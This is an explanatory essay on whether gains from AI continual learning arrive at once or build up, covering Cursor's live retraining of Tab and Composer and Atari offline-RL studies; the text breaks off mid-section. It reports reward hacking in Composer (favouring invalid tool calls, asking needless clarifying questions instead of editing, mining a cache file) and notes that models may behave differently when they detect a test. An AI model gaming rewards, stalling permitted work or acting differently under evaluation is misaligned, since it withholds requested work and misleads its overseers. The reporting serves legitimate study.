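# Whether gains from AI on-the-job learning arrive at once or build up over time

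## The question, and the arguments on each side

On-the-job learning, which researchers also call continual learning, is lasting improvement in an AI system from the work it does after release. People learn this way without trying. An accountant who joins a firm in January knows by June which clients send their receipts late. Most AI systems in use today cannot do this. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, learns from an enormous amount of text before release and does not change afterward.

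Researchers are trying to build AI models that learn on the job, but it is unclear how quickly such models would improve. By the time a developer ships one, it will already have years of recorded sessions with earlier models. The new model might learn from all of them at once and be much better the same day. Or the old recordings may teach little, so that useful experience only starts to accumulate after release and the gains build up over weeks and months, as they do with a new employee. The speed of these gains would affect how much warning employers and safety testers have, and whether the company that ships first stays ahead.

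### Why use alone changes nothing

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the output its developers want and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes learning as fundamentally the updating of a model's weights.

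Answering a user, by contrast, doesn't change the weights. The computer only reads them and combines them with the user's text to produce a reply, so the millionth user gets the same weights as the first. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them either.

Developers freeze the weights partly because training a network on something new overwrites the numbers that held its older knowledge, so thoroughly that researchers call the problem catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in the largest ones. Constant updating would also let anyone who talks to the model influence it, and Transformer gives the example of users who set out to make it racist. So developers update the model in batches, often mixing old training material with the new so that it keeps what it had learned. They release each result as a new checkpoint, a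 saved version of the weights that can go into service.

A system can store what it learns in five places, one of which is its weights. Developers can change all the weights, or they can use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the main weights alone and trains a small added set. The added set takes about as much memory as a short phone video, but it cannot hold a large change in skill.

The context is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels. If a person reads and thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, a month of work would fit, at 1.2 million tokens, but three years would be far too long, at 44 million. A model can learn within a context, but it normally loses what it learned when the session ends. The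 podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any work a person can). He drafts an essay with a model passage by passage. Its early suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph and tells it so. By the end of the session, the model has lost everything it picked up about his style.

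Memory files are notes or databases outside the model, from which software copies the relevant parts into the context. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is using such files. The surrounding program, which researchers call the scaffold, determines when to call the model, how to divide up a task and what to check before going on. A programmer (or, in some experiments, the model) can rewrite the scaffold after a failure. Tools are functions the system can call, such as a script that fetches invoices. Once someone adds a tool, it works in every later session.

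When the gains arrive depends partly on where the learning is stored. A note or a tool takes effect as soon as it exists, though Patel thinks that condensing rich experience into a text summary will be brittle outside software work. A change to the model's weights requires a training run and then a check that nothing else broke.

### Backlog and flow

An AI system that gains the ability to learn on the job has two sources of experience. The backlog, or stock, is all the sessions and action records already in storage on the day the ability ships. The flow is the new experience that arrives each day after that. For example, a restaurant owner might have eight years of order slips and complaint cards that she has never looked at. If she hires a manager who learns from such records, he can get through the backlog as fast as he can read, but he has to wait until tonight to learn what tonight's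 diners send back.

A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what a system saw, what it did and what followed during one task. The system can learn much more from a trajectory that also includes an outcome signal, meaning evidence of whether the work was good. For example, the record might show that the user kept an edit, that the user complained or that a support ticket closed. An outcome signal may not show what would have worked better. If a restaurant records only that a customer returned the soup, it can't tell whether less salt would have helped.

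Training data is on-policy if it was produced by the model now in training, and off-policy if it came from a different or older model. On the first day, a backlog of recorded work is almost entirely off-policy, because the new model has hardly done any work yet. The backlog records the older model's mistakes, in situations the new one might never encounter, and contains no examples of mistakes that only the new model would make.

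The usable fraction, *u*, is how much a unit of backlog teaches compared with a unit of fresh experience, from 0 to 1. If the backlog holds *S* sessions and *F* new ones arrive each day, learning from the whole backlog is equivalent to *u* × *S* / *F* days of fresh work. The restaurant's drawer holds about 2,900 days' worth, so the manager gets the equivalent of 290 days from it if *u* is one tenth and 29 if *u* is one hundredth. This estimate is crude, since the thousandth returned soup teaches less than the first. But much of the disagreement about timing is about the size of *u*, though people usually don't name it.

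Learning can also be private or pooled. Private learning stays with one user or firm, as a restaurant manager's knowledge stays in his restaurant. Pooled learning goes into the model that everyone uses, as if a chain's head office collected what all its branch managers had learned. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects both, and thinks that merging many users' separately updated weights back into one model may be the harder technical problem. Private learning in the weights is expensive because a computer serves a model efficiently only when it handles many requests against the same weights at once. Patel roughly calculates that a large model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. A lone user with his own weights might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. Private learning in the weights would then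 reach large organisations first, and everyone else would probably share a pooled model or keep their private lessons in notes.

### A jump, or a clock that starts at release

Patel wrote his June 2025 essay out of frustration with language models. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours using them to build small tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and help with essays. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but rewriting the models' instructions produced no similar improvement. He concluded that AI would disappoint in the near term, but he was far more bullish about what would happen once models could learn on the job: "we'll see a huge discontinuity in the value of the models."

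The claim is that each copy of a model would learn its job as a person does, and that a developer could merge what thousands of copies had learned in thousands of jobs. People cannot merge what they have learned in this way. Patel thinks a system like that might become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, quite rapidly and with no further advance in algorithms.

Patel's claim is about the flow of new experience rather than the backlog. He describes copies spread across the economy that learn while they work, and the learning is fast because so many copies work at once. If a million copies each worked an eight-hour day and a developer merged the lessons overnight, the model would take in about 4,000 working years of experience every day. But after the first day, that experience would consist of a million single days of work, and no copy would yet have seen how a three-month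 project turns out. Repetition would also reduce how much the model learned. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubted that the millionth consultant agent would see much that the others had missed.

In a comment on that December essay, a reader countered that a company's agents might need a thousand times more data than a person to get good at a job and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

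Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a slower process in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He argued that a human being is not an AGI either, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up the difference by learning continually. So he did not expect the first superintelligence to arrive with every job already mastered. He imagined "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", sent off to become a programmer or a doctor, and he thought deployment would involve a "learning trial-and-error period". Patel compared this to a labourer joining an organisation, and Sutskever agreed. When Patel asked whether many copies merging their lessons would set off an explosion, Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible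 but would not say how rapid, since the worker would be very efficient but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

The argument rests mostly on the analogy, which leaves out the records. A fifteen-year-old who spends a month with a hospital's case notes is still not a doctor, which is the intuition behind the trial-and-error period. But doctors write case notes for one another and leave out what every doctor knows, while an AI agent's log can include every step it took. Experiments would be needed to show whether that makes the log better to learn from, and Sutskever's company had no product in service to run them on.

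In August 2026 Patel wrote that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February but released it to the public only in June. Once models learn mainly from deployment, he argued, a gap like that means "ceding four months of deployment learning". A rival's model might be worse at release but improve by doing real work while the better model was still unreleased.

That holds to the extent that a model learns more from fresh experience than from recorded experience. During those four months the developer's older model would stay in service and keep adding to the store of recorded sessions, and its own staff would be using the new one. If the new model could learn nearly as well from the older model's sessions as from its own, the developer would lose little by holding it back. If it could learn almost nothing from them, the loss would be about as large as Patel says. His argument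 about customers has the same weakness. He expects firms to find it expensive to change supplier once models learn, because leaving would be like firing an employee with months of context and training a new one from scratch. But a firm that had kept its own logs could give them to the new supplier's model on the first day, and the amount of context it recovered would again depend on what fraction of the logs the model could use.

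### What the recordings could already teach

The argument against a slow start is that the sessions have already happened, and many of them are stored. Patel himself argued in the December essay that AI workers with full human ability would be far easier to take on than people, because they "could read your entire Slack and Drive in minutes" (a firm's chat archive and its shared files) and immediately acquire the skills of the other AI employees. This fits poorly with the August picture of months of context that a customer cannot do without. One way to reconcile the two is to separate facts from skills. A chat archive can record who approves invoices, but it cannot teach someone to play the saxophone, which is Patel's favourite example. A line of students who each read the previous student's notes and never practise will not produce a player.

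For plenty of office work, though, the records may be enough. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's complaint about essay writing that if a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to correct the model, someone could collect past examples of such exercises and put them into the context at the start. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thought the podcasting tasks would probably be solved by simple fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) with a bit of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. He also thought nobody had yet made this easy to use. Patel's old transcripts, paired with his editors' versions, would be natural training material. Greenblatt also doubted how much on-the-job learning mattered. He wrote in June 2025 that models fell short at autonomous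 software engineering mostly because they were bad agents or got confused, which learning on the job would not have fixed.

Greenblatt's reply under Patel's June essay comes closest to a calculation on either side. He put a human brain's lifetime computing at perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each example as the best human learners do, with the same amount of computing, existing hardware would produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. He took this as a sign that models will either learn less from each example or need much more computing to learn as much. Either would limit the gains on the first day, because a model that learns little per example would get little out of old sessions, and one that needs a great deal of computing per example might take months to process them.

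As Sutskever described it, developers currently apply reinforcement learning to long tasks by letting the model take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps, having a grader score the final answer, and applying that one score to every step. Many stored sessions break off without a score. Greenblatt named two things at which models lag people, reliable self-checking and how much they learn from each update. A model that could reliably judge its own work could go back and score the old sessions, so better learning methods would raise the value of the backlog. Even then, finding out what would have happened if the agent had taken another route would require trying that route.

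Language-model agents collectively gain experience of AI research far faster than any one person does, yet they still fall short of capable researchers at running a whole project. This is awkward for both sides. Perhaps nobody has yet found a good way to learn from the records of that experience, and finding one would bring a large gain. Or perhaps the records lack whatever human researchers learn from, in which case no learning ability could find it there.

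### Whether the ability itself comes suddenly

The arguments so far depend on the ability to learn on the job being released on a particular day. Whether that will happen is a separate question from how quickly the gains would follow, and people often confuse the two. A complete method could appear overnight and then need months of experience to produce gains. The method could also improve slowly over years, with each improvement producing gains at once when applied to stored records.

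Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks a sudden arrival is plausible. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, he called the lack of on-the-job learning the sort of limitation that is true "until one day someone discovers a magic trick", and gave reinforcement learning on models' written-out reasoning as an example. The newsletter Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nested Learning, a much-praised Google method, lets some layers of a network change quickly while others hold steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was no breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. In August 2026 Patel still described working continual learning as something in the future.

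Patel has always expected on-the-job learning to arrive gradually. Even in the June 2025 essay where he predicted a discontinuity, he expected "a broken early version" first, because competition pushes developers to release whatever they have. In a December essay he compared continual learning with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have been improving it ever since. Patel thought some company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, that others would soon work out how to copy it, and that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. He granted that if a complete solution appeared suddenly, whoever had it would win the race. The two essays are consistent, since developers could close the huge gap between a model that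 cannot learn on the job and one that learns like a person in steps.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that follows the next few years of AI development month by month, describes the steps fairly concretely. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, summarised this part in a reply to the June essay. Every week, and eventually every day, the developers add another fine-tuning run on top of the last, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. They use this crude method in early 2027 and replace it with a more elegant one around the middle of the year. A comment under Patel's December essay describes the same progression, from updates every few months today to monthly and then weekly updates.

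Kokotajlo and Patel disagree mainly about dates. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds on human-like learning for any office job by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds on flexible continual learning by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's date was earlier because he expected AI systems able to do most of the coding to speed up research, so that advances that feel many years away would arrive within one year.

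If on-the-job learning arrived gradually, less backlog would be left to learn from. A developer that updates its model every week would have only a few days of new sessions waiting when it moved to daily updates, so no single release would have years of untouched experience to draw on. The old sessions could still produce a jump if a better method learned more from them than the first round of training did. In *AI 2027*, the chance for that comes in mid-2027, when the elegant method replaces the weekly patches. The size of the jump would depend on how much the weekly training had missed.

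## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours on live use

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write much of the code. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The company has trained two of its own models on users' reactions, updating each several times a day. This is the clearest working example of learning from flow. Because the reactions are pooled across users, the models can learn what programmers in general want, but they don't learn any one firm's code.

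### Learning when to show nothing

The first of the two models, Tab, tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion shown produces an outcome signal almost at once, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

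Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions. It could have trained a small separate model to predict whether a user would accept each suggestion, then hidden the unlikely ones. A programmer who reverse-engineered GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022 found a filter like this, which used eleven facts about the situation and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers thought a filter would work but preferred to change Tab itself. They used a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that varies the model's choices slightly at random to find which ones earn more reward.

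In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to show nothing when *p* is lower. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

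Each round of releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If they had been accepting 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, the number of unwanted suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 that the old model showed.

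A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warned that focusing on it too heavily can favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's reward accounts for size, which should help, but the company did not publish how much code users kept.

### The five-hour loop

Composer, the second model, is an agent. A programmer gives it a request, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Cursor trains it mainly in simulation, where it attempts coding tasks on copies of real software projects and a program scores the results. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote that they added training on live use because they could simulate a programmer's computer fairly easily, but not the programmer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave another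 reason to want real sessions in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then behaves differently.

A cycle starts when Cursor deploys a checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert them into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version in case it has become worse in an unexpected way. The tests include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the results show no serious decline, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the next cycle begins. Each cycle takes about five hours.

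Cursor has not disclosed the details of the reward. Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two signs that Cursor uses when it tests changes to the software around its models. One is the keep rate, the fraction of the agent's code that is still in the project after a fixed time. The other is a language model's judgment of whether the user's next message suggests satisfaction, as when they move on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, as when they paste in an error report.

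### What the live test measured

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing what happened. Jackson and colleagues reported that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They gave no starting values, but if 80 of every 100 edits had survived before, a 2.28% relative gain would bring that to about 82.

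Cursor also did not say how long the gains took to build up, which matters most here. It published *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) on 9 February and the results on 26 March, 45 days later. If live training began at release and never stopped, there was time for at most 216 five-hour cycles. The published figures fit steady improvement over those six weeks, which would support the view that gains build up slowly. They fit equally well with gains that came within the first week, in about 34 cycles, and then levelled off, which would be much closer to a jump.

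Nobody outside Cursor has confirmed the figures. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, uses Tab as a case study but gives Cursor's own numbers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an attempt to build a similar loop for code completion. The project had too few real users, so a language model rated each completion from 0 to 10 instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench scores from Cursor's public leaderboard. Outsiders can test a finished Composer model, but measuring what live training added would require access to Cursor's users.

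### Why old logs stay out of the loop

At 400 million requests a day, Tab alone handles about 146 billion a year. Cursor nevertheless trains on data that is a few hours old, because of how policy gradient methods work. They estimate which way to adjust the weights with the formula

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for the model's action and *R* for the reward. *π* is the probability that the model takes that action, and *J* is the average reward. The left side is the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average over actions, and the formula holds only if the current model produced them. Once an update changes the weights, the logged actions come from an earlier version of the model, so their average gives a somewhat wrong direction.

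Jackson and colleagues add that off-policy training raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose an old checkpoint filled its code with needless comments and users deleted them. A few updates might fix the problem. If training continued on the same old sessions, every further update would penalise comments, until the model stopped writing useful ones. Fresh sessions would show that users had stopped deleting comments.

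The logs may still be useful. Behdin and colleagues point out that Cursor needs fresh data because of the method it chose, not because of the problem itself. A filter like Copilot's could learn from stored acceptances and rejections. In terms of the earlier estimate, Cursor's practice suggests that the usable fraction *u* is low for policy gradients, but it might be higher for a different method.

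Old data may also have helped Composer in another way. Before its reinforcement learning, Composer 2 went through what Cursor calls continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, most of it code. The Sequoia Capital interviewer suggested that Cursor could do this on such a scale because so much code passes through its product, and Cassano agreed. It is not clear how much of the training text came from users' sessions. This kind of training doesn't need the current model's own actions, so it can use a backlog of data.

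The drawback of fresh data is that live feedback is noisy. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, so a hard task doesn't count against the model. A real user sends a request once and reacts once. If she complains, the code may have been bad, or her request may have been vague. This noise averages out slowly, and halving it takes four times as many sessions. The RLinf team ran into the same difficulty and had to give up a training method that compares several answers to one request. The method they used instead can produce noisier updates.

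The live loop therefore waits for a very large batch before each update, and the training computers sit idle for much of that time. Cassano called it "pretty inefficient". In simulation, training and practice run at the same time and each update takes 5 to 15 minutes, so one live cycle lasts as long as 20 to 60 simulated updates. The practice sessions lag slightly behind the latest weights. To reduce this lag, the system can swap in new weights partway through a session, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

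### Faults that appeared in live use

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Failing a task normally brought a negative reward, but an invalid call prevented that reward from being counted, so training favoured invalid calls on tasks Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

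The second was harder to see. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Over time, it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, since programmers' requests are often vague. But nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

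The same reward calculation improved Tab. Tab earns zero when it shows no suggestion, which is meant to stop it from showing suggestions that would probably be wrong. Composer also earned zero when it wrote nothing, even though its users had asked for code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done. But complaints discourage cheating only if they affect the reward. In the first case, Cursor was discarding the sessions in which users had most reason to be unhappy. In the second, the engineers found the problem in a chart of edit rates. The second case also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If a model makes only the edits most likely to be right, a larger share of them will survive, so the 2.28% gain would mean less if Composer was also editing less often. Cursor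 says it stabilised the behaviour, but it did not publish the edit rate alongside the other figures.

Simulated training produces reward hacks too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered the function's definition from a leftover cache file. A developer can find that sort of trick before release, but Composer's needless questions depended on a person being there to answer them, and its broken calls exploited the way Cursor filtered live data.

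Cursor could not have found either habit in older sessions, because both grew out of the live training itself. This is a reason to expect some delay even if a backlog turns out to be very useful. A developer who trained on years of records would still need live use to find out what the training had gotten wrong, since its own tests might not be enough. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writes that live tests catch cases where the agent's work looks right to a grader but feels worse to the programmer.

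### Live gains and new generations

Cursor released three generations of Composer in less than five months. The table gives their scores from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, along with those of Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Cursor built Composer 2 from. SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public tests of coding and command-line work, respectively.

| Model | Released | Main change | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
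|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | first version | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 20 times more reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | starting point for Composer 2 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | continued pretraining, then large-scale simulated reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 came out 38 days after Composer 1.5 and scored 17 points higher on CursorBench. Cursor credits the gain to the two stages of training in the table. It similarly credits the improvement in Composer 2.5, released in May, to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes its existing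 tests.

The live gains look small beside this, though one is measured in CursorBench points and the other in the percentage of edits that survive. An A/B test of Composer 2 against Composer 1.5 on kept edits would put them on the same scale. The people who built the loop seem to regard live training as a finishing step. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the computers that serve Composer during its training, called it "the cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day be a big cherry.

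The gain may be small partly because Composer has already learned the easy lessons before users see it, by practising on a great many tasks built to resemble their work. Cursor can't skip this practice because, as Cassano explained, people won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback. So the two or three per cent measures what live use adds to a model that simulation has already trained well. In work that is hard to simulate, such as managing a client's accounts, live use might add much more, but it would also be harder to get a model good enough to start.

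Each new generation also interrupts the buildup of gains. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, not from Composer 1.5, and then used the same Kimi checkpoint as the base for Composer 2.5. Any weight changes that Composer 1.5 gained from live use did not carry over to Composer 2, unless Cursor passed them on another way, for example by training the new model on the old one's answers. The corrected reward and the data pipeline carry over, so each new model can start learning from live use sooner. But its gains from live use start from zero, which makes it harder for flow to build the lasting lead that Patel expects.

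### Longer tasks, slower feedback

The loop can run every five hours because most requests are short. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on bigger jobs in the background, users may come back every few hours or less often. Cassano said Cursor was still shortening the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it later because a model can't learn from a task until the task is over.

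Fewer reactions also make a batch slower to fill. A programmer who used to send twenty short requests a day and now sends three long ones gives Cursor about a seventh as many judgments. If all users made the same change, a batch of the same size would take about seven times as long to collect. Each judgment may be more informative, though. Jackson and colleagues expect clearer feedback because the user is looking at a finished piece of work rather than one edit. If clearer feedback means that fewer sessions are enough, the delay would be smaller.

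Long tasks also worsen the problem that Sutskever described, of one final score standing for every step. One bad tool call among hundreds barely affects that score. To deal with this, Cursor used short written hints when training Composer 2.5. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training software went back to that moment, inserted a list of the available tools and recorded how the model's next choice changed. It then adjusted the weights so that the model's choice would shift the same way without the hint. Cursor still used the final score to train the model on the session as a whole. This method lets a developer get more from each long session, but a person or program has to spot the mistake and write the hint.

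Cursor is also looking at versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. That would be a step towards private learning, but a limited supply of feedback would be a problem there too. Each update to the shared model uses billions of tokens from Cursor's whole user base, and one firm produces only a small part of that. A firm's own version would have to update less often, or its updates would be noisier.

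## Experiments in learning from another agent's recordings

Cursor trains on sessions a few hours old because its method needs actions from the current model. Other methods accept actions from any model, and researchers have tested several of them on another agent's recordings. Two of these tests, which seem to give opposite results, used Atari video games, where a program can play millions of rounds and the score shows how well it did.

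### Two Atari experiments

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained new agents only on recordings of DQN, a game-playing program from DeepMind. DQN estimates how many points each possible joystick move will eventually bring and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. It learned 60 games by playing them, moving almost at random at first and improving over 50 million moves per game. The researchers saved every move, with the screen before it, the points it earned and the screen after it.

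The new agents' scores use a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained DQN is 100%. A second DQN that learned from the recordings reached a median of 83% and beat the original in 17 of the 60 games. Changing one component, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, raised this to 112% and 41 games. The best method, which trains many estimates at once and mixes them in random proportions, reached 124% and 49 games. An agent could therefore learn from another player's recorded games and outperform that player.

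The new agents could learn from weak play. Trained on only the first tenth of the recordings, from when DQN was still much weaker, they beat the best play in that data on most games. The amount of data mattered more than its quality. In a test on five games, a random tenth of the full recordings was enough to roughly match DQN, but a hundredth was far too little.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed their design from a 1963 psychology experiment. Richard Held and Alan Hein had coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the one in control developed adequate eyesight. Ostrovski's team paired two copies of a DQN variant in the same way. The active agent learned by playing, while the passive agent trained on the same moves in the same order and played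 only when being tested. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent, copied it, then stopped the original from learning but kept it playing. The copy became the passive agent and trained on the original's games. Although the copy began as a strong player and the games were played just as it would have played them, its play collapsed in all but the easiest games.

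### Why the two results differ

The original DQN did badly from recordings in both studies, so they disagree less than they first appear to. The studies also used very different amounts of data. Agarwal's agents could draw on 50 million moves spanning all of DQN's training, while the passive agent drew on the most recent million. Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that this explained the contrast, but when they let the passive agent draw on a larger store, it mostly declined more slowly and still ended up far behind.

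Agarwal and colleagues saw a decline too. Their agents got worse if training went on too long, so they tested the agents in live play during training to decide when to stop. A developer with nothing but recordings couldn't do this. Even the optimistic result therefore relied on some fresh experience, though only for testing.

The variety of recorded moves also mattered. When Ostrovski's team made the active agent choose more of its moves at random, the passive agent came closer to matching it. DQN makes many random moves early in training, so Agarwal's recordings showed what happens after many bad choices as well as good ones. Companies rarely have recordings like that, because a released model behaves in much the same way from one month to the next. In that respect it is closer to the frozen player, whose copy got much worse when trained on its games. Companies' recordings do cover a great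 variety of users and requests, and often several generations of models.

The most useful finding for a developer is that the gap shrank substantially when only 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training moves came from its own play. At 50% the gap disappeared, so the half that came from the other agent was about as useful for training as fresh play would have been. The usable fraction *u* therefore depends on both the recordings and how much new experience a developer mixes in. If products behaved the same way, each day of new sessions would let a developer learn from four to nine days of old ones, and a three-year backlog would take roughly four to nine months to use up. That is a loose extrapolation, since a language model starts with far more knowledge than an Atari agent does.

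### What a recording leaves out

A recording cannot show what would have followed from an action that nobody took. In DQN's case, it is easy to see how this does damage. After each move, DQN updates its estimate with the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total of future points after move *a* in situation *s*. The move earned *r* points immediately and led to situation *s′*. The number *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later points count a little less. The maximum covers every move *a′* available in the new situation, including moves the old agent never tried there, for which the network can only extrapolate from similar situations.

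Suppose that at some point in a game, going left is worth 10 points and going right is worth 4, and the old agent nearly always went left. The network learns the value of going left from thousands of examples, but it has almost no examples of going right and might estimate its value at 12. An agent that picks the highest estimate will then always go right. In live play it would earn 4 points, and after a few tries the estimate would fall. An agent that trains on recordings never gets those 4 points, so the wrong estimate stays. Because the rule uses the maximum estimate, the error also spreads to the estimates for the situations that led up to this one.

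To check how much of the harm came from passing errors back, Ostrovski and colleagues put the active agent's estimates into the right-hand side of the passive agent's rule. The exaggerated values disappeared, but the gap between the agents narrowed only a little, so most of the harm came from the wrong guesses. The gap narrowed far more, and closed in some games, when the passive agent learned to copy all of the active agent's estimates, including those for moves it had not made. Logs of a language model could hold similar extra information if they kept the model's probabilities for the options it did not choose.

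Long tasks make the problem worse, because each different choice leads further from the recording. Suppose a new model would repeat each step of an old session with 90% probability. It would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of reproducing a 50-step session in full, and on average it would depart from the recording at the tenth step. If a training method needed whole sessions of the kind the new model would produce, *u* would be about 0.005, and 100,000 stored sessions would be as useful as about 500 fresh ones. For a three-step exchange with the same 90% agreement, *u* would be about 0.73, and for a 50-step session with 99% agreement, it would be about 0.6.

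The calculation understates how useful old sessions are when different steps lead to the same result. For example, a coding agent that opens two files in the opposite order ends up with the same information. The calculation also understates their usefulness to methods that learn from one step at a time, since the situation at step 30 of an old session was real even if the new model would never have reached it. But a much better model presumably agrees with its predecessor less often, so a big improvement between generations would make the old sessions less useful to methods that need the two models' steps to match.

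*Hindsight* methods learn from single steps. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), the model reassesses a recorded action after seeing what it led to. The model is then trained to make the choice it reached in hindsight without seeing the outcome. The feedback doesn't contain a better action, so the model has to use its own judgment to correct the recorded one, and it never tries the alternative during training.

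### Running the old tasks again

A stored session also contains the task, so the developer can discard the rest and have the new model attempt the task. The model then learns from its own attempts (on-policy) instead of another agent's (off-policy). This is the best argument for large early gains, because re-running old tasks takes computing power but not months of waiting.

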